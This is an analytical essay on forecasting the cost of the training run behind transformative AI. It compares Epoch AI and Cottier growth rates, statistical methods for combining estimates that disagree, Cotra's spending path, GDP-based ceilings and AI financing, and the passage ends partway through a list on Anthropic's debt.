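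Cottier and colleagues also estimated what developers paid for the hardware behind 40 of the models they studied, and found growth of 2.5x a year. Longer training runs can't explain why this is higher than the 1.9x for supercomputers, because both figures are purchase costs. The two datasets cover different periods, however, and the supercomputer data include government machines. Summit, an American government system that led the ranking in January 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. An expensive machine that early would lower the estimated growth rate, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Computing power also grew more slowly in leading government and academic systems, at 1.9x a year, than in company systems, at 2.7x.

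Company systems are more relevant to a forecast of training cost, because companies carry out nearly all large training runs. The largest company systems had about ten times the computing power that the largest runs needed, so a developer could enlarge a run for some time without building a bigger system.

Growth has been faster since August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since then, which is 3.3x a year. If computing per dollar improves by 0.17 OOMs a year, the cost of the chips at the record site grows by about 0.35 OOMs a year, or 2.2x.

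### Where the figure of 3.5x comes from

Epoch AI gave two growth rates in November 2026. Its rate of 5x a year for the training compute of frontier language models is a trend among the top five models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Its rate of 3.5x a year for training costs is given without a starting date. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, attributes to Epoch AI rates of 2.4x a year since 2016 and 3.5x a year since 2020, both for the hardware and energy cost of the final training run.

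Other Epoch AI publications give different rates. The title *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) implies about 2.8x a year. Epoch AI gives a rate of 2.4x with its later cost table, which lists 59 models from September 2016 to July 2025.

Fitting lines to the costs in that table helps to explain the differences. The costs are rounded, so the results are approximate.

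| Models counted | Number | Growth (OOMs a year) | Yearly multiplier | Growth without Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model since 2016 | 59 | 0.44 | 2.7x | 0.42 |
| Every model since 2020 | 38 | 0.66 | 4.6x | 0.63 |
| Top five by compute at release, since 2020 | 27 | 0.57 | 3.7x | 0.52 |
| Only models that set a new cost record, since 2016 | 7 | 0.33 | 2.1x | 0.29 |

All 59 models give a doubling time of just over eight months, which matches Cottier and Rahman's title. The stated 2.4x a year probably predates the newest models, because it matches the result of the 2024 paper, whose data ended in 2023. The top-five rule gives 3.7x a year since 2020, or 3.3x without Grok 4, the most expensive model in the table. The published 3.5x lies between these, so it most likely comes from a similar group of models over the same period.

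Much of the difference between 2.4x and 3.5x comes from the dates covered, because costs have risen faster since 2020 than over the whole period since 2016. Two cheap models from 2020 and 2021, LUKE and ViT-G/14, also raise the rate for the 38 models since 2020. They cost about $4,000 each, and leaving them out lowers the rate from 0.66 to 0.60.

### Which rule best fits a transformative system?

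Cottier's question is about one future training run, so the best rule for choosing which systems to count is the one that would select that run. Which rule would do so depends on what kind of project produces transformative AI.

Few people expect it to come from an average notable system, which cost about $80,000 to train in 2022. The argument for the all-systems rate is statistical. The rate is based on many more systems, changes little between periods, and sets a minimum for long-run growth in the cost of training the largest systems. It also did better than the top-ten rate in the 2020 test.

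Cotra's method needs the most that anybody would pay for a training run, and the record for the most expensive run is the closest measure of that. But the cost table contains only seven record-setting runs, and a single model, Grok 4, moves their growth rate from 0.29 to 0.33. An expensive run that a company kept secret could change the rate just as much.

A distance rule like the one behind the large-scale category would be suitable if a developer made an exceptional bet, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. But it gives a flatter trend than other rules, even on the same data.

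Some forecasters might prefer to follow only language models, or only one company, because they expect the technology behind today's best systems to lead to transformative AI. This shrinks the sample and makes it easier to mistake the trend for catching up. Epoch AI found compute growth of 10.9x a year for OpenAI's main GPT models, but that estimate is based on five models and has an interval of 4x to 63x. A company's total spending doesn't solve the problem either, because it includes experiments and serving customers. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that this total is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.

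Counting the top five or ten models by compute seems the best compromise. The transformative run then only has to be one of the largest, not the largest ever, and there are enough models to fit a line. Since 2020, this rule suggests cost growth of 0.5 to 0.6 OOMs a year, well above the 0.38 that the 2024 paper found for 2015 to 2023. The choice of period therefore matters at least as much as the choice of rule.

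All of these rules assume that the most capable systems are also among the largest, but recent evidence makes this less certain. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. A year earlier, Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

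LessWrong user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment that "most" does not rule out the company's strongest models having used more. If so, the most capable models could still be among the largest.

Counting compute has also become harder. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also improve models with methods such as training on another model's outputs, and the usual totals often leave out the compute these methods use.

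In principle, a forecaster could select models by capability and measure how their training costs have grown. This would address Cottier's question most directly, but AI companies usually keep training compute secret, so outsiders lack the cost data. If better algorithms allow a developer to build transformative AI without one of the largest training runs, extrapolating even a correct growth rate for the largest runs would overstate its training cost.

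## Combining growth rates that disagree

A forecaster who has settled on a definition of cost and a set of systems can still end up with several growth rates. Cottier had three in 2023, all in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year:

- 0.51 for all 124 notable systems, using the average trend in chip prices (Method 1)
- 0.44 for the 48 systems that he knew had used Nvidia chips, using the prices of those chips (Method 2)
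- 0.25 for the 25 large-scale systems, using Method 1

His report for Epoch AI first combines the rates from Method 1 and Method 2, which gives 0.49 for all systems. It then combines that with the large-scale rate to get 0.39, which he later adjusts.

Statisticians have many ways to combine estimates that disagree. *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) discusses a variety of them. Three are enough to explain what Cottier did and what he could have done instead.

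### Three formulas

Suppose two sources estimate a growth rate as m1 and m2, with standard deviations s1 and s2. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the estimate.

**Inverse-variance averaging** gives each estimate a weight proportional to 1/s²:

m = (m1/s1² + m2/s2²) / (1/s1² + 1/s2²)

1/s² = 1/s1² + 1/s2²

This is the right method if both sources measure the same quantity, neither is biased, and their errors are independent. The result is always more precise than either source alone. But m1 and m2 don't appear in the formula for s, so the interval is just as narrow when the estimates contradict each other as when they agree.

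**A weighted mixture**, which statisticians call a linear pool, adds the two probability curves:

f(g) = w × f1(g) + (1 − w) × f2(g)

Here f(g) is the probability density at growth rate g, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. To simulate a mixture, a computer draws from the first curve with probability w and otherwise from the second. This suits a forecaster who thinks that one of the sources is right but doesn't know which. The mean and variance are

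m = w × m1 + (1 − w) × m2

s² = w × s1² + (1 − w) × s2² + w(1 − w)(m1 − m2)²

The last term makes the mixture wider when the sources disagree.

**A logarithmic pool** multiplies the curves instead:

f(g) ∝ f1(g)^w × f2(g)^(1 − w)

The symbol ∝ means that the curve is then rescaled so that its total probability is 1. If either source gives a growth rate almost no probability, so does the pool. The method therefore suits a forecaster who trusts each source to rule values out. For two normal distributions the result is also normal, with

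1/s² = w/s1² + (1 − w)/s2²

and a mean that weights the estimates by w/s1² and (1 − w)/s2². If both weights were 1, this would be inverse-variance averaging. Because they add up to 1, the pool treats two sources as no more evidence than one, which is sensible if they mostly repeat each other.

### Why mixtures tend to be too wide

The linear pool is the most common of these methods, but it spreads probability too widely when it combines different calibrated forecasts. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove this overdispersion in *Combining Predictive Distributions*.

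Mixing calibrated forecasts can produce a forecast that is too wide. Suppose that Y is the sum of A and B, two independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One forecaster sees only A and predicts a normal distribution centred on A with a variance of 1. Another sees only B and does the same with B. Both are calibrated. An equal mixture of their forecasts has an average variance of 1.5, but the error of its mean has a variance of only 0.5. Anyone who saw both A and B would know Y exactly. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that, in theory, the best approach is to combine the information behind the forecasts and make a new forecast from it, but that this is often impossible because forecasters reveal only their conclusions.

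Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem in general. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, warns that linear pooling can produce forecasts that are both badly calibrated and too vague. One remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool. For two forecasts, it is

F(g) = B(w × F1(g) + (1 − w) × F2(g))

where each F is the probability that growth is g or less, and B is a curve with two adjustable parameters that can squeeze or stretch the mixture. If both parameters equal 1, B has no effect. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that the parameters and the weight have to be estimated from training data. A weather forecaster has thousands of past forecasts to use for this. Nobody has a record of past forecasts of what transformative AI will cost, so Cottier had nothing to fit the curve to.

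The extra width of a linear pool is probably an advantage for growth rates. Gneiting and Ranjan say that linear pools often work well in practice because the forecasts they combine are too narrow. Cottier's intervals are almost certainly too narrow, since they leave out uncertainty about which systems to count.

### Combining 0.51 with 0.44

The 90% intervals are 0.45 to 0.57 for Method 1 and 0.34 to 0.52 for Method 2, which imply standard deviations of about 0.036 and 0.055. The table compares the three ways of combining the two estimates. The logarithmic pool uses a weight of 0.7 on Method 1.

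| Way of combining | Growth (OOMs a year) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance averaging | 0.49 | 0.44–0.54 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.50 | 0.43–0.56 |
| Cottier's published mixture | 0.49 | 0.37–0.56 |

The central estimates agree because the weights are nearly the same. Inverse-variance averaging puts 69% of the weight on Method 1. Cottier mixed the estimates in Guesstimate, an online tool that calculates with ranges by drawing random samples. His text doesn't list the weights, but a mixture of 0.51 and 0.44 has a mean of 0.49 only if Method 1 gets about 70% of the weight.

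His cost predictions suggest a similar weight. He combined predictions of $500 million and $200 million for an average system in 2030 into one of $350 million. If he mixed them on a logarithmic scale, he gave the $500 million prediction a weight of about 60%. This is only a rough check because all three dollar figures are rounded.

The widths differ because averaging assumes that both methods estimate the same rate, while the mixture assumes that only one of them is right. With a weight of 0.7, the mixture's variance is about three times that of the inverse-variance average. Just over a third of the mixture's variance comes from the gap between 0.51 and 0.44. The low end of the published interval comes almost entirely from Method 2, because Method 1 gives almost no probability to growth below 0.40.

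### Two estimates from the same data

Inverse-variance averaging would be valid only if the errors in the two methods were independent, and they aren't. All 48 systems in Method 2 are among the 124 in Method 1, and both methods use the same estimates of training compute. If the compute estimate for GPT-3 is too high, its estimated cost will be too high in both.

The difference in prices between the two methods doesn't affect growth either, since both give a slope of 0.44 on the 48 shared systems. Cottier explains that the delay between a chip's release and its use in training stayed roughly constant, so using actual chips shifts the trend line by about seven months without changing its slope. The gap between 0.51 and 0.44 therefore comes from the 76 systems that Method 2 leaves out.

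*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a model that allows for such dependence and stays fairly simple when the distributions are normal. For a weighted average of two estimates whose errors have correlation ρ, the variance is

s² = w² × s1² + (1 − w)² × s2² + 2w(1 − w) × ρ × s1 × s2

If two estimates are equally precise and equally weighted, the variance of their average is s1² × (1 + ρ)/2, where s1² is the variance of each estimate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging halves the variance if the errors are independent, but if their correlation is 0.9, it lowers the variance by only 5% and shrinks the interval by 2.5%.

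Assuming a correlation of 0.9 between Cottier's two estimates widens the averaged interval from 0.44–0.54 to 0.42–0.56. This is still narrower than the published mixture's interval, and a correlation of 1 would barely widen it further.

The true correlation is probably lower than 0.9. If the 48 systems were a random sample of the 124, the correlation would be about the square root of 48/124, or 0.62, and the interval would be 0.43 to 0.55. The two estimates also differ by 0.07, whereas estimates with a correlation of 0.9 would typically differ by about 0.03. A correlation of 0.9 would be more plausible between estimates that priced the same 48 systems in two ways.

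Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For n equally precise sources that all have correlation ρ with one another, the variance formula gives an equivalent number of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.9, two sources provide as much information as 1.05 independent ones, and a thousand provide as much as 1.11. Fitting more regressions to the same database therefore adds little certainty about the growth rate, even if they all give similar answers.

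Dependence can also change which estimate deserves weight. In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) found that shared information can affect a combined estimate in surprising ways, as Cottier's figures illustrate. If the 48 systems were a random sample of the 124, the most precise combination would give Method 2 no weight, because the full dataset already includes the sample's information. If the two methods' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the weight on Method 2 would be about −0.6, and the combined rate would be 0.55, higher than either estimate. This happens because the errors usually point the same way and Method 2's are larger, so a low result from Method 2 suggests that both estimates are too low. The 0.55 figure is not a sound basis for a forecast, because it depends entirely on a correlation that nobody has measured.

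A mixture avoids these problems, since its formula doesn't include the correlation and adding a near-duplicate source can't make it narrower. But Methods 1 and 2 aren't really rival answers, and Cottier had the data behind both. He could have combined the data directly, using actual chip prices for the 48 systems and the price trend for the other 76, and doubling those 76 costs to match Method 2's higher level. Since the methods agree on the slope for the shared systems, the result should be close to 0.51.

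Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of a training run grew by 0.38 OOMs a year using amortised hardware costs and 0.40 using cloud prices. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13) in a test that allows for correlated errors. They kept the amortised estimate as their main result and used the other as a check. This is better than averaging the two estimates, because the calculations share most of their data.

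### Combining all systems with the largest ones

The second mixture combines the all-systems rate of 0.49 with the large-scale rate of 0.25, whose 90% interval before rounding was 0.16 to 0.34. The published result is 0.39, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.55. Its mean implies a weight on all systems of

w = (0.39 − 0.25) / (0.49 − 0.25) = 0.58

or about 0.6. Since the 0.49 was already a mixture, the final result is about 41% Method 1 on all systems, 17% Method 2 and 42% the large-scale trend.

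Cottier probably calculated the mixture with the rounded range he published, 0.1 to 0.4, rather than the large-scale range of 0.16 to 0.34. The rounded range would put the low end of the mixture at about 0.14, much closer to his 0.13 than the 0.19 or so that the large-scale range would give.

The weight is a judgement, and it has a large effect on predicted costs. The table shows the predicted future cost of a training run that costs $100 million today.

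| Weight on all systems | Combined rate (OOMs a year) | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | $32 billion |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | $130 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | $500 billion |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | $2 trillion |
| 1 | 0.49 | $8 trillion |

Cottier doesn't explain why the all-systems rate should get more than half the weight. Elsewhere in the report, he says he considers the large-scale trend more predictive of the long-run limits on training cost, which would seem to justify giving the all-systems rate less than half. One argument for his choice is that the all-systems rate comes from five times as many systems.

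The other two ways of combining the estimates work badly here. Inverse-variance averaging gives 0.36, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.43 that excludes both estimates, 0.49 and 0.25. It assumes that both measure the same underlying rate, but the gap between them is three times the standard deviation expected for the difference between two independent estimates of one rate. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the assumption is almost certainly wrong. A logarithmic pool with Cottier's weights gives 0.38, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.48, and puts the most probability on values that are unlikely under both estimates.

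### A number between two peaks

Using only the mixture's mean has the same problem. The mean, 0.39, lies between two peaks in the probability curve, one near 0.25 and a higher one near 0.50. The large-scale regression gives about a 0.5% chance of growth of 0.39 or more, and Method 1 gives less than a 0.1% chance of growth of 0.39 or less. Only Method 2 puts much probability near 0.39. A reconstruction of the mixture with a weight of 0.58 and the rounded large-scale range puts about 9% of the probability within 0.03 of 0.39 and about 28% within 0.03 of 0.50.

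The best single growth rate then depends on how one measures accuracy. The mean, 0.39, minimises the expected squared error in the growth rate. The median, between 0.43 and 0.44, minimises the expected absolute error. A rate of about 0.50 has the best chance of being nearly right. Cottier asked which rate would give the "most accurate prediction" but did not say which measure of accuracy he meant.

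A more basic objection is that the two rates measure different things: 0.49 is the growth rate in cost for the average notable system, and 0.25 is the rate for exceptionally large ones. Both could be right about the past, and their average would then describe neither group. On this view, a forecaster should decide which group a transformative system will belong to and use that group's rate.

The mixture can be defended as a description of uncertainty about the future. Nobody knows whether spending on the largest runs will keep growing slowly or grow as fast as spending on AI systems in general. If a forecaster gives the faster trend a 58% chance of prevailing and the slower one 42%, their forecast should be exactly the mixture that Cottier calculated. On this defense, the mixture describes what Cottier believed, and the weight is a probability about future spending, which the regressions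 can't supply.

The reply is weaker for growth rates between the peaks. In a mixture of two trends, one or the other prevails, but growth could also settle in between. Since the two trends can't both last, growth may speed up for the largest systems and slow down for the rest, and both could end up near 0.39. The middle values are therefore more plausible than the mixture implies, which supports his central estimate better than the calculation does.

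Cottier and colleagues faced a different kind of disagreement in 2024, when they estimated what Google pays for its TPU chips. For the TPU v4, they estimated about $2,200 per chip from manufacturing costs and about $12,100 from the prices of comparable Nvidia chips. They considered the first figure too low and the second too high, so the true figure probably lay between them, and they took the geometric mean, about $5,200. A midpoint is a good estimate when the sources are bounds like these, but when they are competing predictions, it may be a value that neither supports.

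### The 2024 estimate of 0.38

The 2024 estimate for frontier models, 0.38 with a 90% interval of 0.29 to 0.47, was almost the same as Cottier's combined rate of 0.39. This agreement is weak evidence that the mixture works, for several reasons.

The new figure measures past growth from late 2015 to 2023, a period that mostly overlaps with the old figure's. It also comes from a later version of the same database, so the two results aren't independent. Cottier was asking about growth from 2023 until transformative AI, and one extra year of data provides little evidence about that.

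The test was also easy to pass, because any weight between 0.17 and 0.92 on the all-systems rate would have put the combined rate inside the 2024 interval. The match is therefore almost no evidence about whether 0.58 was a good choice. It is also less close for other versions of the 2024 result. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raises the 2024 rate to 0.47, a statistically significant increase that puts it much nearer to the all-systems rate of 0.49.

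The match may also be partly a coincidence. The AlphaGo systems and the selection rule lowered the 2023 large-scale estimate. Combining it with a higher rate for average systems brought the result closer to the frontier rate, but that higher rate wasn't based on frontier costs specifically. If the large-scale estimate had been 0.38, the same weights would have given 0.44.

Agreement with one later figure also has to be weighed against disagreement with others. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure, 0.54, is closer to 0.49 than to 0.39.

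## One constant rate for growth that is expected to slow

Every rate in Cottier's mixture describes past growth, and few forecasters expect spending on training to grow that fast for decades. Anyone who wants a single constant rate has to lower it to account for the expected slowdown. How much to lower it depends on when growth slows and when transformative AI arrives.

### The average depends on the arrival date

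Suppose the cost of the largest run grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year for five years and by 0.15 a year after that. If transformative AI arrives T years from now, and T is at least five, the average growth rate until then is

g = (0.5 × 5 + 0.15 × (T − 5)) / T

The average is 0.5 for an arrival in year five, 0.27 for year 15, 0.24 for year 20 and 0.21 for year 30. It never falls to 0.15, because it always includes the early years of faster growth.

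A forecaster who is unsure about the date can't simply use a middle one, because the chance of an early arrival raises the best rate by more than the chance of a late one lowers it. If years 5, 15 and 30 are equally likely, the mean of the three averages is 0.325, while the average for the mean arrival date, between years 16 and 17, is 0.255.

Spending growth also helps determine the date. If chips improve by 0.17 OOMs a year and algorithms don't improve, the spending path above would close the 4.3-OOM gap between Grok 4 and the low end of Cotra's estimates in about eight years, with spending growing by an average of 0.37 OOMs a year. Closing a 10-OOM gap would take about 26 years, with spending growing by an average of 0.22 OOMs a year. Two forecasters who agree about spending in every future year can therefore need different constant rates if they disagree about how much computing a transformative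 system takes.

It is cleaner to forecast the path itself, as Cotra did in 2020.

### Cotra's spending path

Cotra's model includes a forecast of willingness to spend, meaning the most that any developer would pay for the computing in one training run in a given year. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her reasoning at length. The path has three stages:

- Up to 2025, spending doubles about every six months (0.6 OOMs a year) and reaches $1 billion.
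- From 2025, it doubles every two years (0.15 OOMs a year).
- Once it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest country, it grows only as fast as that GDP, which Cotra put at 3% a year (0.013 OOMs).

Cotra expected the slowdown after 2025 because she thought even rich companies would find it noticeably harder to fund and justify training runs above $1 billion. She calculated the slower rate by working backwards from an estimate of spending in 2040. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, each held more than $100 billion in cash, and large technology companies were worth roughly ten times their cash. Cotra guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value to train a potentially transformative model, which would raise $100 billion to $500 billion, and she expected these companies to grow. Since a whole project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing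 for its final run, she settled on about $100 billion for the final run in 2040.

Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires growth of 0.13 OOMs a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra's report rounds this to two years, which would give about $180 billion in 2040. Her spreadsheet uses 2.5 years, which gives $64 billion. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* leans towards her figure but objects that the chain of reasoning needs a lot of assumptions.

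Cottier lowered his own rate partly because of Cotra's 0.15 OOMs a year. But in her model, the slow growth comes after five years of very fast growth. Costs would have to grow by 0.26 OOMs a year to get from Minerva's $3.3 million in mid-2022 to Cotra's $100 billion in 2040. Starting from $380 million in 2025, Cottier's final estimate for that year, the rate is 0.16. Her 0.15 is therefore a sensible guide to growth after 2025 but too low for a period that begins in 2022.

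The first stage of Cotra's path has held up fairly well. She expected costs to double every six months, or grow 4x a year, and Epoch AI has measured growth of 3.5x a year since 2020. Her dollar amounts were too high; she expected an $80 million run by the end of 2021. In 2022 she wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become a little less likely because technology shares had fallen. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes her forecast of willingness to spend as close, and attributes her late date for transformative AI mostly to underestimating progress in algorithms. The slow second stage began only in 2025, so there has been little time to test it.

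Forecasters can also expect too much of a slowdown. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave a median forecast of $35 million for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024. Their forecasts for 2050 imply that the cost would then double every 8.4 years, or grow by 0.04 OOMs a year. Some argued that costs had levelled off at around $10 million, or that the trend could last only a few more years. Epoch AI estimates that the costliest run had already passed the superforecasters' 2024 median by 2023.

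### A trend that would have reached US GDP

A much faster trend gave Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, their case for a slowdown. Researchers at OpenAI had found in 2018 that the computing used by the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, or by 1.06 OOMs a year. Lohn and Musser extended this to the end of 2021 and priced the result at Google's cloud rates, which gave a training run costing just over $450 million. They then worked out when the trend would pass some famous expenses, assuming that the price of computing stayed the same:

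| Expense | Amount | Date the trend passes it |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | Over $20 trillion | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would delay the last date only slightly, to November 2026 if the computing that a dollar buys doubles every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubles every two. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

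The prediction that the trend would break was correct. The most expensive known runs still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the trend may have failed as early as 2020. When GPT-3 came out, it used less than a fifth of the training compute that the trend predicted for the largest model. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, from the same research centre, also describes slower growth at the start of the 2020s. But compute for frontier language models has still grown by about 0.70 OOMs a year since 2020, so the unsustainable trend slowed by only about a third.

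Cottier thought $450 million was far too high for 2021, and was 70% confident that the most expensive run that year cost less than a tenth of that. Lohn and Musser told him they had meant the figure to illustrate the trend, not to estimate that year's record. The starting cost barely matters at such a fast growth rate, since a tenfold error in it moves the later dates by less than a year. At 0.2 OOMs a year, the same error would move them by five years.

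Cottier counts their argument that spending can't reach 100% of US GDP as a further reason to go below 0.39, though it's hard to see why. At 0.39 a year from Minerva, the cost of a run wouldn't reach US GDP until about 2040. Cottier also had his own limit of 1% of GDP, and a limit of 100% adds nothing to that.

### Cottier's ceiling argument

In his report for Epoch AI, Cottier used the 1% limit to check whether 0.39 was plausible:

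- Nobody will pay more than about 1% of US GDP for one training run. He rounded GDP to $20 trillion, so the ceiling is $200 billion.
- The most expensive run so far, Minerva's, cost about $3 million.
- At 0.39 OOMs a year from 2023, the cost reaches the ceiling in 2035.
- The chance that somebody spends $200 billion on one run by 2035 is more than 10% but not more than 50%.
- So the best guess for the growth rate must be less than 0.4.

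Cottier thought growth of 0.4 or more was less likely than not. Read literally, this is consistent with 0.39 but conflicts with the mixture behind that number. A reconstruction of the mixture puts about 56% of the probability on growth of 0.4 or more. A small change would remove the conflict.

The statement about 2035 is also equivalent to a growth forecast. With the start and the ceiling fixed, a run reaches $200 billion by 2035 if and only if growth is at least 0.4, so both events have the same probability. The argument adds no new data, but it converts a growth rate, which few people can judge intuitively, into a sum of money that they can compare with other sums. Cottier compared it with Alphabet's 2021 revenue of $258 billion. He thought it implausible that Alphabet would spend most of a year's revenue on one run at that time, but very plausible that a company would spend that much ten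 or more years later.

#### The starting cost

The $3 million estimate of Minerva's training cost is the weakest premise. It comes from Method 1, and Cottier's own corrections double it twice, to about $13 million. Most of Minerva's compute went into training PaLM, an earlier Google model, and outside estimates of PaLM's cost range from $9 million to $23 million.

Minerva probably wasn't the most expensive run of 2022 either, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year, according to the *Report on frontier model training*. The 2024 cost paper put the amortised cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million, and the *Report* estimates about $60 million to rent the hardware on a long commitment. Cottier had thought it more than 70% likely that Minerva held the record, even counting runs not yet announced.

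A higher starting cost leaves less room for growth before the ceiling. The highest constant rate that doesn't reach the ceiling before 2035 is

log10(ceiling / starting cost) / years until 2035

| Starting point | Cost | Highest rate (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva, as Cottier used it, from 2023 | $3.3 million | 0.40 |
| Minerva with his own corrections, from 2023 | $13 million | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, amortised cost, from 2023 | $40 million | 0.31 |
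| Cottier's independent estimate for 2025 | $200 million | 0.30 |
| Cottier's all-things-considered estimate for 2025 | $380 million | 0.27 |

With a better starting cost, the argument rules out 0.39 for anyone who shares Cottier's view of 2035. He could have used the argument to justify most of the reduction he instead made by intuition.

The 2025 estimates also show that he was already thinking of growth in two stages. If Minerva cost $13 million in mid-2022 and the record was $380 million at the start of 2025, costs grew by about 0.6 OOMs a year in between. If they then grow by 0.2 OOMs a year until they reach the ceiling, the average for the whole period is about 0.26. His final rate of 0.2 therefore fits a forecast that starts in 2025 better than one that starts when he wrote.

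#### The height of the ceiling

Cotra chose 1% by looking at megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years. Apollo cost about 3.6% over its four most expensive years. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives similar annual figures for the peak years, 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for Apollo. Lohn and Musser's figure for a year of Apollo, 2.2%, is much higher than the figures from either source.

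These costs are for whole projects, but the ceiling applies to a single run. If a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, as Cotra assumed, a run at 1% of GDP would belong to a project costing 2% to 10% of GDP. The low end is slightly more than the Manhattan Project and the high end is nearly three times Apollo's peak years, so 1% is a generous ceiling for a single run by that comparison. An older estimate, *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, gives $10 billion to $100 billion for each of a few large runs a year.

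On the other hand, a company can raise money worldwide, so one could argue for a ceiling of 1% of world output, about $1 trillion. None of this changes the growth rate much. Making the ceiling ten times higher raises the maximum rate over ten years by 0.1 orders of magnitude per year, and letting it rise with GDP adds about 0.01.

### The same argument with 2026 figures

Berg and Ho's figures imply a US GDP of about $30.5 trillion, so 1% is now about $305 billion. The most expensive training run in Epoch AI's table is Grok 4's, from July 2025. The table below assumes the record at that date was a round $500 million. The last column shows the results if the true record was twice as high, perhaps because a developer kept a larger run secret.

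| Growth (OOMs a year) | Run costs $50 billion | Run costs 1% of US GDP | 1% of US GDP, if the record was $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2035 | 2039 | 2037 |
| 0.38 | 2030 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 0.54 | 2029 | 2030 | 2030 |

At Epoch AI's latest rate, 0.54, a training run would cost about $135 billion at the start of 2030. A 2024 projection gave nearly the same amount, $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla told Fortune (2024) that the projection was "a naive extrapolation" of past data and not a forecast that took everything into account.

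If a forecaster still thinks a run at the ceiling is less likely than not by 2035, their best guess for growth from mid-2025 has to be below about 0.29. The argument now depends on whether that opinion is still reasonable.

#### One run and the whole industry

Spending on AI has grown greatly since Cottier wrote. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that capital spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026. That is about 3% of US GDP, several times Apollo's share in its peak year. The 1% ceiling, if applied to all AI investment, would already have been too low.

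But the ceiling is for one run, and a year's capital spending buys equipment that many companies will use for several years, much of it to serve customers. At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers with the most computing probably had less than half of the world's total. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is a sixth of what a run at the ceiling would cost. If all of that went to research, which it doesn't, and final runs took the 10% to 23% of research computing that Denain and Wu found at other developers, all of OpenAI's final runs for the year would together cost $5 billion to $12 billion.

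It would also need about $2 trillion of hardware. At the depreciation rate in the 2024 cost paper, new hardware loses about 15% of its value in six months, and a six-month run would have to use up $305 billion of value. One developer would therefore need hardware worth two years of the whole industry's spending at the 2026 rate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. At that price, $2 trillion buys about 53 gigawatts of capacity, roughly nine times New York City's average electricity use.

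That is very hard to imagine by 2030, so growth of 0.54 a year probably can't last until the ceiling. It is easier to imagine by 2035 if AI companies' revenue keeps multiplying. Cottier's range of 10% to 50% still looks about right.

Growth could slow well before the ceiling. According to Epoch AI's analysis of who uses the world's AI computing, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently expanded faster than the industry. If the two start with a 20% share and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. For their computing to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from a base of around $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI starts to dramatically speed up economic growth.

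The cost of a single run has more room to grow than a company's total computing budget, because developers could give the run a larger share of the computing they already have. At 0.54 a year, the record run would cost as much as OpenAI's whole 2026 computing budget by early 2029. After that, its cost could keep growing at that rate only if budgets had also grown a lot.

#### Whether lenders will pay

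Cotra and Cottier both judged what companies could afford from their cash, market value or revenue. Anthropic's recent borrowing suggests that this can set the limit too low. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the expansion:

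- $34.5 billion pays for Google chips that Anthropic will lease for five years.
- About $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites.

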